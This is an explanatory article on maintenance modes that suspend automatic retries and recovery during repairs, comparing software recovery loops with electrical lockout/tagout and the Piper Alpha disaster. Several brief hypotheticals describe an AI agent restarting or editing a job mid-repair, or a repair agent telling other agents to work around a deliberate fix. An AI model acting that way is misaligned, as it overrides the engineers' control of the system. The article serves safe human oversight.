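# Maintenance modes for AI systems: suspending automatic retries and recovery while people work

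## What automatic recovery is and why it must stop during repairs

Automatic recovery lets a computer system respond to failures without waiting for a person. The system repeats a request that got no answer, restarts a crashed program, or moves work from a broken machine to a working one. AI training relies on automatic recovery because, according to the documentation of PyTorch, a widely used library for training neural networks, one failed process can disrupt an entire job.

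A maintenance mode is a state in which a system is not allowed to start retries, restarts or recovery actions on its own while people work on it. It is needed because recovery software acts on signals such as a missing reply or a stopped process, which look the same whether a machine broke or an engineer switched it off.

### A crash, a restart and an open file

Suppose an engineer is training a small model on one rented machine in a cluster, a group of machines under common control. During the night the machine fails and the job stops. While the job is stopped, the engineer corrects the code that reads the training data, which means changing two files that depend on each other. Meanwhile, the scheduler, the program that assigns machines to waiting jobs, has put the job back in its queue. A machine becomes free when the engineer has saved only one of the files, and the scheduler starts the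 job again.

Everything in that story can happen when the software is working as designed. Under Slurm, a common scheduler for such clusters, a job that loses its machine goes back into the queue unless the user opted out when submitting it, as AWS's *Scenario 2* describes for single-machine jobs on rented capacity. Slurm then restarts the job's script from the beginning, without using any previous checkpoint (a saved copy of the job's state). According to the manual for Slurm's *sbatch* command, Slurm moves no user files except the script itself, so the script reads everything else from wherever the engineer keeps it, in its current condition. The mismatched files may make the job crash at once, which is the better outcome, because otherwise it can train for hours on wrongly read data and write its new checkpoints over the good ones.

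### The parts of automatic recovery

A retry repeats a failed operation without a new human request. *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, from the Amazon Builders' Library, justifies retries on the grounds that large systems seldom fail as a single unit. Usually only some requests fail, or requests fail only briefly, so sending the same request again often works. The sending program commonly learns of a failure when its timeout, the longest time it will wait for an answer, runs out. But the operation may have succeeded and only the reply been lost, in which case the retry performs it twice. Engineers guard against this by making operations idempotent, meaning that repeating them has no further effect.

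A health check is a periodic test of whether a program still works. Kubernetes, open-source software that runs programs on clusters, has a health check called a liveness probe, which is meant to catch programs that are running but stuck. Kubernetes' *Pod Lifecycle* prescribes a restart when a program fails the probe more times than a set limit allows. An engineer who freezes a program to inspect its memory can cause the same failures. The chip maker NVIDIA offers similar software for training, which monitors progress, detects processes that have stopped responding, and restarts the work from the last checkpoint, either inside the existing job or as a new one.

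By default, Kubernetes restarts a program whenever it ends, even if it succeeded. It can also be set to restart programs only after an error, or never. If one process in a training job fails, PyTorch's launcher, torchrun, tries to restart all of the job's processes from the last saved snapshot. An engineer who stops one process to examine it may therefore cause the others to restart too.

Failover is the automatic transfer of work from a component judged faulty to another. Operators of databases and other services that must not go down group their machines into high-availability clusters to allow failover. If a machine in a cluster malfunctions, the managing software may also fence it, cutting it off or shutting it down so that it cannot damage shared data.

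Many of these functions rely on a recovery loop, software that repeatedly compares a system's state with the wanted state and acts to remove the difference. Kubernetes' *Controllers* explains this with a thermostat, which measures a room's temperature and turns equipment on or off until the room reaches the temperature a person has set. A Kubernetes controller does the same with a written description of what should be running. Such a loop can interfere with repairs, just as a thermostat may turn on the heating when someone opens a window to repair the frame.

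AI systems add two more parts. An agent is a language model that chooses and carries out a series of actions with tools, such as reading an error log, editing a file and starting a program. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that runs its tool calls, keeps its context and restarts it. Some developers build harnesses on Temporal, software that carries multi-step programs through failures. Temporal recommends placing language model calls in units called Activities. By default, it retries a failed Activity until the call succeeds or someone cancels it. The model may also choose to retry a failed step, regardless of the harness's retry settings. In the training example, an agent told to keep the run alive could notice the crash before the engineer does and edit the same two files.

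### Backoff slows retries without ending them

Software that retried at full speed would add load to a system that may already be failing from overload. Most retry software therefore uses backoff, a rule that lengthens the wait between successive retries, usually up to a cap:

wait = min(cap, initial × factor^n)

Here *initial* is the wait before the first delayed retry, *factor* is the number each wait is multiplied by to get the next, and *n* is the number of delayed retries already made. Kubernetes and Temporal both double the wait each time. Kubernetes starts at 10 seconds and caps the wait at 300 seconds, while Temporal starts at 1 second and caps it at 100 seconds.

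| n | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes, wait in seconds | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Temporal, wait in seconds | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 100 |

If every attempt fails immediately, these defaults produce 15 delayed restarts in the first hour under Kubernetes and 41 retries under Temporal. Kubernetes also restarts the program once, without delay, after the first crash. If the program then runs for ten minutes without trouble, Kubernetes treats the next crash as a first one.

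During the long waits between retries, a person doing repairs can easily mistake five minutes of quiet for a stopped system. The person also cannot reliably work between retries, because many programs add jitter, a random variation in the wait that keeps many clients from retrying at the same moment. The version in the library of Deno, a system for running JavaScript programs, shortens the computed wait by a random share. At the highest jitter setting, the next attempt can come at any time between zero and the full wait.

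### Three ways recovery harms a repair

A recovery loop can reverse what a person has just done. Argo CD, a tool that keeps a Kubernetes cluster in line with settings recorded in a version-control system, does this through an option called self-heal. According to its documentation, the option is off by default, and Argo CD then doesn't automatically correct manual changes to the live system. With the option on, a deviation from the recorded settings triggers a new synchronisation, and the default delay before a repeat attempt is 5 seconds. If an engineer lowers a limit by hand to stop a service from overloading a database, Argo CD may undo the change within seconds. The proper fix is to change the recorded settings, but during an incident people often change whatever is quickest to reach.

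Recovery can also act on a half-finished state, as the scheduler did in the training example. The documentation for argocd-agent, a component that connects clusters to Argo CD (and has no language model in it), describes a case where recovery does this and also reverses a person's change. Someone deletes an application entry directly on a cluster, and Argo CD begins cleaning up by deleting the entry's resources. The component then detects an unauthorised deletion and recreates the entry, but with a stale record of the last synchronisation. Argo CD reads that record as a completed operation and does not synchronise again. The application is neither fully removed nor properly restored, and its entry stays out of sync with its own settings. SUSE, a Linux company, warns that maintaining high-availability clusters without a suitable mode risks services starting in the wrong order, configuration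 records that disagree between machines, and even data loss.

Where the system controls machinery, recovery can move equipment while someone is within reach. Suppose a warehouse robot stops because a strip of packaging covers its sensor, and a technician reaches in to remove it. Clearing the sensor ends the fault condition, so the repair itself causes the controller to resume the interrupted task with the technician's arm still in the way. Electrical crews face the same danger from reclosers, switches that automatically restore current to a power line after a fault. Backups may undo the damage to data in the other cases, but they can't undo an injury, so a maintenance mode that is adequate for a training cluster may be far too weak for a robot.

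### What a maintenance mode is not

An emergency stop halts a system's current activity as fast as possible because harm is close or under way, but it may not keep the system from restarting. A recovery loop may treat the stop as another failure. For example, when someone kills a program under Kubernetes, a controller can start a near-identical replacement. A person who has to stop a system and then work on it therefore needs to suspend automatic recovery as well.

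A permanent shutdown changes the wanted state to "off", so the recovery loop has nothing to correct, whereas a maintenance mode leaves the wanted state unchanged and suspends its enforcement. Pacemaker, an open-source manager for high-availability clusters, makes a similar distinction for a single service. Red Hat's *Performing cluster maintenance* describes one command that stops a service and prevents the cluster from starting it again, and another that leaves the service as it is and prevents Pacemaker from acting on it.

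A read-only mode blocks changes that come from users. GitLab, a platform for storing and testing code, has a read-only mode called "Maintenance Mode". While it is on, users cannot push code or start, retry or cancel test runs. But background jobs keep running, and because they can change the system's internal state, GitLab's documentation advises administrators to consider disabling some or all of them by hand. One of these jobs, the scheduler for test runs, can keep creating runs throughout the maintenance, and they may all start in a burst when the mode ends.

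A mode that only silences alarms is the easiest to mistake for one that suspends automatic recovery. Akuity sells a managed service built on Argo CD and on Kargo, a tool that promotes new versions of applications from one stage to the next, such as from testing to production. Akuity's *Maintenance Mode* for Kargo excludes a component from health monitoring and alerts until a time that the user sets, while applications "continue to work and promote normally". Its *Maintenance Mode* for Argo CD works the same way, and applications continue to synchronise and deploy. As the company states openly, both modes are meant to prevent false alarms during planned work. But an engineer who relied on the name could switch the Argo CD mode on, edit a live setting by hand, and have self-heal revert the edit seconds later while the alarms were muted.

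Pacemaker's maintenance mode suspends recovery. According to *Administrative Modes* from ClusterLabs, the project behind Pacemaker, the cluster does not start or stop services in this mode, and it pauses its recurring checks except those on services that should be stopped. Pacemaker also has an "unmanaged" mode, in which it takes no action but keeps checking and reporting failures. SUSE's *Performing Maintenance Tasks on Cluster Resources* recommends this mode for some troubleshooting. Alarms and recovery can therefore be suspended separately, and a label such as "maintenance" may mean that either or both are suspended.

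A team that suspends automatic recovery must notice and handle failures itself until recovery resumes. For example, while Pacemaker is in maintenance mode, a service will not fail over if its machine shuts down, and SUSE tells administrators not to reboot any machine during this kind of work.

### The order of the task

SUSE describes cluster maintenance as four steps: determine the workflow, apply a mode, do the work, and return to normal operation. A system with several independent recovery loops needs more steps.

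1. Find every loop that can act on the system. Pacemaker's mode disables only Pacemaker's own management of services, and SUSE's *Executing maintenance tasks* warns that two neighbouring programs stay active and may still fence a machine. Retries in different layers can also multiply one another.
2. Choose what to suspend. The scope may be one service, one machine or the whole cluster, and anything left running must not interfere with the work.
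3. Trigger the mode before touching anything. In the training example this means holding the job in the queue before opening the first file.
4. Lock the mode, so that nobody ends it by accident, and check that it holds. A command that returns without an error is weak evidence. In Temporal's *Activity Operations*, a successful reply to a pause request means only that the service accepted the request, and an attempt already under way may run to its end.
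5. Do the work.
6. Return to automatic operation on purpose, with the system in a state fit for recovery to act on. When a Pacemaker cluster leaves maintenance mode it checks its services and then starts or stops any that need it, as Red Hat's *Putting a cluster in maintenance mode* describes. Temporal starts an overdue retry the moment someone lifts the pause, so an engineer who lifts it with one of the two files still unsaved is back at the beginning.

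## How electrical and industrial workers keep equipment from restarting

Electricity companies put automatic retries on power lines long before AI training clusters existed. Line workers and factory mechanics have had decades to work out how to keep equipment off while someone is working on it. US law now requires much of their practice, and it describes the steps in enough detail to compare them with software maintenance modes.

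### The recloser, a retry loop on a power line

*Disabling Reclosers and Remotely Operated Devices*, a guide from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), describes how a recloser works. When an overcurrent occurs, the device opens and cuts power to the line. After a preset time, it closes again. If the fault is still present, the device reopens, and it repeats this cycle until the fault clears or it reaches a set number of attempts and locks out, meaning that it stays open.

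Reclosers, like retries in general, are useful because many faults are temporary. If a branch blows against a wire and then drops to the ground, the line needs no repair crew. A recloser stops retrying sooner than Kubernetes or Temporal with their default settings, but even one more attempt can kill a line worker. If a worker's tool slips and bridges two live conductors, the recloser opens and the arc goes out. Seconds later, the recloser restores current to the same spot, where the worker may be stunned, burned or still in contact.

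Section 1910.269 of Title 29 of the US Code of Federal Regulations (2020) covers work on electric power systems. Its paragraph (q) requires employers to disable automatic reclosing when workers install or remove conductors that cross over live conductors of more than 600 volts, where a falling cable could land on the live line. It requires the same for live-line barehand work, in which workers insulated from the earth and from other conductive objects handle a live conductor directly. The federal rule for construction work, reproduced by the legal reference site FindLaw, also includes this requirement for barehand work. All of these requirements apply only where the design of the device allows reclosing to be disabled. OSHA's guide omits that condition when it describes barehand work, so someone who read only the guide would think the protection more complete than it is.

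Employers must disable only the reclosing feature. Neither clause restricts the device's ability to open, so a recloser set to non-reclosing should still cut the current at the first fault and then leave the line dead until a person closes it. A crew on a live line depends on that first trip, so switching off the whole device would put them in more danger. With reclosing disabled, even a branch that briefly touches the line causes an outage for customers, which lasts until someone has checked on the crew and restored the supply by hand.

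### Dead lines and the switches that could revive them

When the crew wants the line de-energised, paragraph (m) of OSHA's *Electric power generation, transmission, and distribution* prescribes the steps in a fixed order. One member of the crew takes charge and asks the system operator, who controls the network's switches, to de-energise a particular section. Every switch through which a known source could feed that section must be open. The employer must make each switch inoperable if its design allows, and must hang a tag on it that forbids its use and shows that people are at work.

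An open switch protects workers poorly if something else can close it. The employer must therefore also look for automatically and remotely controlled switches that could do so, disable the automatic or remote feature where the design permits, and hang tags at the points of control, which may include a desk far from the line. According to OSHA, system operators use remote switches to move heavy loads and to restore customers after an outage, and a dead line with a crew on it can look very much like an outage. These switches work by radio, according to the guide, and stray radio waves have been known to operate them, which could happen even if the control room had promised not to touch the controls.

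Once the operator has given clearance, the crew tests the line with a voltage detector and connects protective grounds, which are cables that join the line to the earth. OSHA requires crews to treat the line as live until the whole procedure is complete. If the earlier steps fail and the line is re-energised, the grounds carry the current away. Their resistance must be low enough not to delay the protective devices that cut the supply.

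Only the person who requested the clearance may release it, unless the employer has transferred the responsibility and the system operator and crew know. Before releasing it, that person warns everyone working under the clearance, makes sure that they are clear of the line and that the grounds are off, and reports this to the operator. If several crews are on the line, nobody may start to re-energise it until all of them have released their clearances. The rule doesn't require tags when a single crew can see and reach the switch and has sole control of it, because tags exist to inform people who can't see the work, and none of those people could close the switch.

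### Lockout/tagout in order

OSHA's 1989 standard *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)*, section 1910.147, covers servicing and maintenance of factory machines where an unexpected start or a release of stored energy could injure someone. The procedure depends on mechanical devices that physically block energy, such as manual circuit breakers, disconnect switches and pipe valves. Lockout means putting a lock on one of these energy isolating devices so that nobody can operate it or the machine until the lock is removed.

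Suppose two technicians have to replace the gripper on a factory robot that runs on electricity and compressed air.

1. Before anyone switches the robot off, they establish which kinds of energy it uses, how much of each, what harm each could do and how to control it. They or their employer also tell the robot's operators what is about to happen.
2. They shut the robot down in the normal way, since an abrupt stop can create hazards of its own, such as a dropped load.
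3. They go to the electrical disconnect and the air valve and set both to off.
4. Each technician puts a personal lock on each device. A lock must identify its owner, serve no other purpose and be strong enough that removing it takes something like bolt cutters.
5. They deal with stored energy by venting the air left in the hoses and propping up the arm so that it cannot fall. If pressure could build up again, they have to keep checking until it no longer can or the work is over.
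6. They verify that the isolation has worked, for example by pressing the start button and seeing that nothing moves.
7. They replace the gripper.
8. They clear away their tools, check that the robot is intact and that everyone is out of reach, and take off their own locks. The operators hear that the locks are gone before anyone starts the robot.

A technician who went straight from step 2 to step 7 would probably be unharmed on most days. The skipped steps protect the technician if someone else restarts the robot, or if the arm drops because air has leaked out of the cylinder holding it up.

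Tagout uses a warning tag where lockout uses a lock. OSHA requires employers to train workers in the limits of tags, which provide no physical restraint and "may evoke a false sense of security". If an isolating device can take a lock, the employer must use one or show that tags, with extra measures such as removing a valve handle, give equal protection. Isolating devices on machines installed since January 2, 1990, must be able to take a lock. At least once a year, someone who does not use a procedure must inspect whether the workers who do use it are following it.

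Individual locks become unwieldy in large jobs. Twenty people working on a machine with ten isolating devices would need 200 locks. A group lockbox reduces this to 30. A coordinator puts one lock on each device and places the ten keys in a box, and each worker then puts a personal lock on the box. Nobody can reach the keys until every worker has removed their lock. The rule also makes one authorised employee responsible for the group and requires a way for that person to find out which members are still exposed.

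At a shift change, employers need a procedure for transferring protection from the outgoing workers to the incoming ones, so that it never lapses.

Technicians sometimes need to power a machine briefly during a repair, for instance to see whether the new gripper closes. OSHA allows this, but not with people still at the machine. The technicians clear away their tools, get everyone out, remove the locks and run the test. Before going back to work, they de-energise everything and repeat the whole procedure, because the earlier isolation no longer counts.

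An employer may remove the lock of a worker who has gone home, but only under a documented procedure that is as safe as having the worker remove it. The employer must verify that the worker is not at the facility, make all reasonable efforts to reach them, and ensure that they know about the removal before they resume work there. Otherwise, the worker could return believing that the lock is still on.

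### Why a stop button is not isolation

OSHA's definition of an energy isolating device excludes push buttons, selector switches and other control-circuit devices. A control circuit carries the signals that operate a machine. Pressing stop sends one of these signals but leaves power available a few centimetres from the motor, so a welded relay contact, a software error or a second start button at the far end of the machine can still start the motor. An open disconnect switch leaves a gap in the supply, so current cannot reach the motor whatever signal the control circuit sends.

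Most of the software modes described so far would fail this test. Pacemaker's maintenance mode, for example, leaves the cluster manager with all the access it needs to start or stop services.

Some employers have argued for years that the exclusion of control circuits is out of date. OSHA's 2019 request for information, *The Control of Hazardous Energy (Lockout/Tagout)*, reported their view that control circuits with approved components and redundant parts are as safe as isolation. It also described a case in which OSHA had agreed. In 2016 the agency granted Nucor Steel Connecticut a variance, a permission to depart from the rule, for grinding the rolls of a steel mill. Nucor's system combined a trapped key with monitored safety relays. Only the holder of the single key, which the company controlled through a group lockbox, could restart the machine.

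OSHA assessed the Nucor system as a whole and found that the exposed workers kept personal control through the key, could check the system by trying to start the machine, and were easy to identify before a restart. It also found that a welded contact or an error in a safety relay would not cause a critical failure without alerting the employees, and that the system resisted bypassing about as well as full lockout does. The agency limited the variance to this one task.

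Nucor had reproduced the essential features of a padlock. The person at risk held the only key, and the machine would not run without it. An ordinary selector switch has neither feature, and the agency's findings give no reason to trust one. Nucor's case is therefore too narrow to support a general argument for control circuits.

Robots have intensified the dispute over the standard. In a 2023 article for SHRM, an association of human-resources professionals, Courtney Malveaux of the law firm Jackson Lewis argued that the standard had become impractical, even obsolete, in many workplaces. He wrote that some robots are calibrated so precisely that cutting their power could make them too inaccurate to use. He added that shutdowns can be costly and possibly less safe, and that manufacturers have designed many robots to be maintained with the power on. The article gives no injury figures for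 either side, and the loss of calibration is by itself an objection about expense rather than safety.

The committee for ANSI Z244.1, the American consensus standard on lockout, has given better reasons for allowing alternatives. According to OSHA, it cited tasks that need power, equipment that needs power to stay in a safe state, and the added risk of repeatedly switching an isolating device on and off. One example is a robot arm held up by power, although a prop under the arm may be a simpler solution than a new rule. The 2016 edition of the standard keeps lockout as the primary method and allows alternatives only after a documented risk assessment and evidence that they protect people effectively.

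The disagreement is therefore about whether an employer can demonstrate that a failure in the control system will leave the machine off, and for which tasks. OSHA gave machine set-up as an example of a task where employers typically use control devices. Its preliminary view was that employers don't typically use them for work that involves taking a machine extensively apart or entering places that are hard to leave quickly. The agency also asked about newer robots that roam within an area or work alongside people, since older robots stood on a fixed base behind a locked door. A battery-powered robot carries its own energy source, so a disconnect on the wall will not isolate it.

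The agency has been slow to act on the answers. O'Connor (2022) reported a target of September 2022 for a proposed rule. Safety+Health's *Lockout/tagout update now "long-term" action in latest regulatory agenda* (2023) reported that the plan had moved to the list of long-term actions, with a target of August 2024. By December 2023 it was back among the proposed rules, according to Safety+Health's *Few changes for OSHA and MSHA in latest regulatory agenda* (2023). Safety+Health's *Trump administration issues latest regulatory agenda* (2026) reported that the agenda of July 3, 2026 sets a target of November 2026. The proposal would probably cover computer-based controls of hazardous energy. Even if it appears on time, the exclusion of control circuits stands until the agency issues a final rule.

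The government has labelled OSHA's plan for a new lockout/tagout rule "Deregulatory". In the agenda entry, which the website SAFTENG reproduces in *OSHA Plans to submit another NPRM for LOTO in November*, the agency argues that the present rule holds back innovation and that a new one could improve safety and productivity. The entry lists the analysis of risks, costs and benefits as still under development. That analysis may matter a great deal, because O'Connor cites an estimate that compliance with the present rule prevents 120 deaths and 50,000 injuries a year.

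### Piper Alpha and the permit that nobody saw

People can also restart dangerous equipment by hand without knowing what is wrong with it. This happened on the night of July 6, 1988 on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the British sector of the North Sea. The explosions and fire that followed killed 167 people. A public inquiry under the Scottish judge Lord Cullen reported in 1990. Much of the physical evidence was gone, so Cullen relied heavily on survivors' testimony and on tests, and his account of the first leak is only the most probable explanation.

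The platform controlled maintenance with permits to work. A permit to work is a written authorisation for one job on one piece of equipment, and it lists the precautions the job depends on. The people responsible for the plant and for the job sign it before work starts and again when the equipment is fit for use.

Piper Alpha had two pumps, A and B, for condensate, a flammable liquid that separates from natural gas. On July 6 pump A was out of service, and two jobs on it had separate permits. One was to overhaul the pump, which the crew had isolated, but the work had not begun. The other was to recalibrate the pump's pressure safety valve, which lets fluid escape before the pressure becomes dangerous. Contractors had removed the valve and fitted a metal plate over the open end of the pipe. They couldn't refit the valve before the day shift ended, so they left it for the next day.

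The night shift knew about the overhaul, but nobody told them at the hand-over that the valve was missing. They did not learn it from the paperwork either, because the platform's staff kept suspended permits in the safety office, away from the control room, and had no reliable way to link permits for the same pump.

At about 9:45 p.m., pump B stopped and would not restart. Without either pump, the platform risked losing its main power supply. The operators knew of one reason pump A was off, the overhaul, and this was easy to reverse because the work had not started. They began bringing pump A back into service. According to Cullen, condensate escaped at the metal plate, which was not leak-tight, and the first explosion followed at about 10 p.m.

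Personal locks of the American kind might not have prevented this. Under OSHA's rule for groups, workers remove their locks when they stop working on the machine, and the valve contractors had stopped for the night. The danger at pump A was that someone would start it while the work was half finished. Preventing that would have required a lock that belonged to the job and stayed on overnight. Cullen recommended that permit systems include physically locking and tagging isolation valves, and that a permit and its isolations remain in force until the equipment was ready to return to operation.

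The inquiry also showed the danger of suspending an automatic response. The platform's diesel fire pumps could start by themselves in a fire, but the crew switched them to manual while divers were in the water, so that a sudden start could not suck a diver towards the intakes. The pumps were on manual on the night of the explosion, and nobody managed to reach them and start them afterwards. An earlier audit had advised leaving them on automatic unless divers were working close to the intakes, but this advice had not been followed. The explosion may have damaged the fire-water system anyway, so nobody can say how many lives the pumps would have saved. But the crew kept the pumps on manual for far longer than divers were in danger, and the whole platform had no automatic fire pumps during that time.

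### What carries over to software

Much of this applies to software with little change, because it concerns who knows what and the order in which people act. In the training example, before stopping the job, the engineer can list everything that might restart it, as a technician lists energy sources such as electricity and air. Holding the scheduler's queue closely resembles the duty to disable remote switches at their points of control, because the scheduler can still choose another machine when one is switched off.

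Group lockout can also be used with AI systems. A scheduler can refuse to start a job while any named person still has a hold on it, so an engineer who finishes early cannot restart the job while a colleague is still working. A second hold could be tied to the repair itself and stay in place overnight, while both engineers are asleep and one of the two files is unfinished. People will also forget to release their holds, and a team can handle this with almost the same rule that covers an absent worker's lock. Before removing the hold, the team checks that the person has stopped working and tries to reach them, and it makes sure they know the hold is gone before they touch the system again.

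Failed tasks and overdue retries collect in software queues during a repair, much as pressure builds up behind a closed valve, so an engineer who has emptied a queue may need to check it again before finishing.

The methods these workers use to verify a shutdown only partly carry over to AI systems. A voltage detector shows whether a line is live now, and with the switches disabled and tagged, that should not change. Seeing that a program has stopped is weaker evidence that it will stay stopped, because it may only be waiting between retries. Trying to start the machine, as technicians do, is a better check to copy because it tests whether the block works.

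Software lacks the physical key. If a technician has the only key in their pocket, anyone who wants to restart the machine must find the technician or cut off the lock, which takes effort and leaves a broken lock behind. A hold in software is a record that any account with sufficient rights can delete in a moment. The recovery software, or an agent instructed to keep the job running, may be using such an account. A password does not help much, because a person can share it and still have it.

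A factory machine also stays in one place, but software such as a Kubernetes controller can start a copy of a program elsewhere while the hold on the original is still in place. A hold on the job and its data is therefore more useful than a hold on the machine running it.

Engineers who want something closer to a disconnect switch can cut the power to a computer they own, or withdraw the credentials and network access that the recovery software needs. Withdrawing credentials only changes a record, so it isolates the system only if the software under repair doesn't have permission to restore them. Where an AI system controls a robot, technicians can padlock the robot's own disconnect switch if it has one, and the current rule requires this for most servicing in American factories.

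## Finding everything that can restart or retry

A technician who locks one valve but misses a second feed can still be hurt. The same mistake is easier to make with software, because recovery loops have no visible pipes or cables to trace, and different teams often install them years apart. Before suspending them, an engineer needs an inventory that lists each loop's trigger, the longest interval between its actions, what it can change and who can suspend it.

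### How much large training runs rely on automatic restart

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that a training job on about 16,000 GPUs stopped 466 times in 54 days, or about once every 2.8 hours. Planned work such as firmware upgrades caused 47 of the stops, and the other 419 were unexpected. Significant manual intervention was needed only three times, and automation handled the rest.

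Newer systems do more than restart the job. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ByteRobust, which supervises model training at the Chinese technology company. In three months it identified 38,236 failures with a clear error signal and 5,948 without one, such as jobs that hung or slowed down. People also restarted jobs 9,582 times to change code or data. One job ran for three months on 9,600 GPUs and spent up to 97% of that time on productive training.

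ByteRobust removes any machine that looks faulty and restarts the job with a standby machine. If its tests find nothing wrong, it restarts the job anyway, in case the fault was temporary. If the job fails again, it rolls back the engineers' latest code and restarts it again. Rollback resolved 12 of 175 incidents in one large job and 14 of 125 in another. ByteRobust also holds non-urgent code changes until the next failure, or for 24 hours by default, and applies them during the restart.

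An engineer who restarts a job several times to test a fix could trigger a rollback that removes the fix. Stopping the job might also trigger a colleague's change that was set to take effect when the job failed.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) records 103 recoveries during 21.9 days of training on 6,144 GPUs. The median time until training resumed was 9.7 minutes, so someone who opens a file after a crash may have little time to work on it before the job restarts. In a later stage of training, automation resolved 89 of 99 recorded failures. The company's system alerts on-call engineers to a job failure only if automation has not fixed it within an expected time, so the job may be running again before anyone learns that it crashed.

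The company used the cluster for other purposes for 1.7 of those days. During the rest, the job recovered about five times a day. If failures came at random, the job would restart at least once during nearly half of all three-hour repairs elsewhere on the cluster.

Automatic restart is much less useful when the fault is permanent. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers 73 days on a cluster of 504 GPUs, where failed jobs restarted after about ten minutes. The company, which makes the cluster's management software, found 12 chains of repeated attempts, four of which resumed training. It compares this 33% success rate with 12.5% for sessions that people started by hand, but a chain contains several attempts, while a manual start is only one. If each successful chain contained one successful retry, 4 of 61 retries worked, or about 7%.

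One chain failed 30 times in a row. At the typical gap of 11 minutes, that would take more than five hours, so the job could easily restart during a repair.

### The layers, from the model outwards

The model itself is the innermost retry loop. An agent that reads an error message may try the step again, and often no setting limits the number of retries.

The harness around the model may resend failed calls. Maestro, a desktop application for running coding agents, does this by default for every agent. When a user runs out of quota, it resends the original prompt after 15 seconds, then after 30, and then once a minute until the prompt gets through. When the model provider's servers are overloaded, it first waits 30 seconds, then lengthens the wait to as much as 30 minutes and keeps trying. It never retries after failures such as invalid credentials, a denied permission or a step that needs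 human approval, so revoking the agent's credentials should stop the retries. Quitting the application also stops them. A workflow engine such as Temporal, by contrast, is designed to continue work after a restart.

Job schedulers such as Slurm and container controllers such as Kubernetes restart programs without regard to what the agent was doing. At a lower level, automatic repair systems act on the machines themselves. At Reflection AI, a machine that fails a health check receives no new jobs, and a separate system tries to repair it by rebooting it, cutting and restoring its power, or handing it to the supplier. The machine must then pass a test lasting two hours or more before it returns to service. A technician who has opened such a machine to replace a part needs to know that software can turn its power off or on.

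Other loops can also affect the system during a repair. An autoscaler adds or removes machines or copies of a program as demand changes, and requests that pile up during a repair can look like demand. A configuration manager such as Argo CD restores recorded settings. Scheduled jobs start at their set times, whatever state the system is in. Client retries come from the programs that call the system, some of which may belong to customers.

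Some teams also assign agents to repair other software. *AlphaLab* (2026) describes a system in which language-model agents run experiments and a supervising agent steps in when too many fail. In one case, more than 45% of the first 15 experiments failed because the agents passed inputs to the test program in the wrong form. The supervisor added a correction to a shared knowledge file, and the error rate fell below 10% within three experiments. If an engineer had deliberately disabled parts of the test program to repair it, the same supervisor might have told every agent how to work around the repair. *Using Large Language Models to Support Automation of Failure Management* (2026) reports a test of a similar idea on 76 failures in the pipeline that builds and tests SAP's HANA database.

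The table gives typical values. The intervals for named products are defaults or settings that one organisation used, so a real inventory needs the values from the system it covers.

| Layer | Trigger | Longest interval | What it can change | Who can suspend it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-chosen retry | An error in the agent's context | No fixed limit | Anything its tools can reach | The agent's team, through the harness |
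| Harness | A failed model call | Maestro: 30 minutes | Resumes the agent's work, including its next tool call | The agent's user |
| Workflow engine | A failed or overdue step | Temporal: 100 seconds | Repeats the step and its side effects | The workflow's owner |
| Job scheduler | A failed job or lost machine | Lablup: about 10 minutes; Slurm: until a machine is free | Reruns the job and may overwrite its files | The job's owner or the cluster team |
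| Container controller | A stopped program or failed health check | Kubernetes: 300 seconds | Restarts or replaces programs | The cluster team |
| Machine auto-repair | A failed machine check | Hours, if repair includes testing | Reboots machines, switches power, moves work | The platform team or cloud provider |
| Autoscaler | A change in load | No fixed limit | Adds or removes machines and programs | The cluster team |
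| Configuration manager | A difference from recorded settings | Argo CD: 5 seconds before a repeat attempt | Reverses manual changes | The owners of the recorded settings |
| Timed job | The clock | Often a day, sometimes a month | Whatever the job's account permits | Each job's owner |
| Client retry | A missing or failed reply | Usually seconds, but the caller decides | Sends the same request again | The caller, perhaps another company |
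| Repair agent | A high error rate or repeated failures | No fixed limit | Code, settings or other agents' instructions | The repair agent's team |

To tell whether a retry loop has stopped, a person must watch for longer than the longest interval between its attempts. If that interval has no fixed limit, watching can't confirm that the loop has stopped, however long it stays quiet.

### Why suspending one layer leaves others live

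A pause usually applies only to the software that offers it, and other layers don't check it. A pause can also miss parts of the same product. GitLab's Maintenance Mode, for example, leaves the scheduler for test runs and other background jobs active, and administrators should switch off automatic deployments separately.

GitLab leaves background jobs on during maintenance mode. It justifies this with the example of a planned failover, where a few extra database writes are acceptable because the system quickly copies them to the standby site. Someone repairing the database by hand doesn't have that protection. They also get no new alerts from GitLab, because maintenance mode stops it from creating any.

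Similarly, pausing a controller that users have added to Kubernetes can leave the built-in controllers running. An operator is an added controller that manages one particular application. dc-tec's *Pause reconciliation for a short manual window* explains how to pause an operator that runs OpenBao, a program for storing passwords and keys. During the pause, the operator stops applying changes and correcting differences from the configured state, but Kubernetes' built-in controllers may still react, for example by replacing a copy of the program that an engineer has stopped. The operator can also still run its own clean-up if someone deletes the application's entry.

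dc-tec gives a command that shows whether the pause is set. That is worth running, but it only confirms that the operator has the instruction. It gives no information about the other controllers.

Loops can also undo each other's suspension. A configuration manager may switch a disabled loop back on, as happened before Reddit's outage of August 2016. Automation can also break improvised holds. On the cluster that Lablup studied, operators kept suspect machines out of large jobs by running small jobs on them, which works only if nothing can displace the small jobs. Lablup suggests letting retries of large jobs displace small ones when spare machines run short, and Reflection AI's scheduler already pauses lower-priority work to find replacement machines.

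### How retries multiply

Suppose an agent writes to a database that is down for repair, and four layers handle the write: the model, the harness, a workflow engine and the client library that sends the request. Each makes three attempts before it reports a failure to the layer above. The client library sends three requests for every attempt by the workflow engine, which makes three attempts for every attempt by the harness, and so on:

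calls = a₁ × a₂ × a₃ × a₄ = 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81

Each *a* is the number of attempts in one layer, including the original one. The total applies when every call fails and every layer is set to retry that kind of failure. If one layer retries without limit, as Temporal does by default, the total has no limit either.

Switching off the model's retries in this example still leaves 27 calls, and switching off the harness's retries as well leaves nine. An engineer may see the load drop and conclude that the retries have stopped, when two layers are still retrying requests to the database.

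Lost replies are more dangerous than plain failures. If the database saves each record but the reply never arrives, the 81 calls can create 81 copies, unless the write is idempotent.

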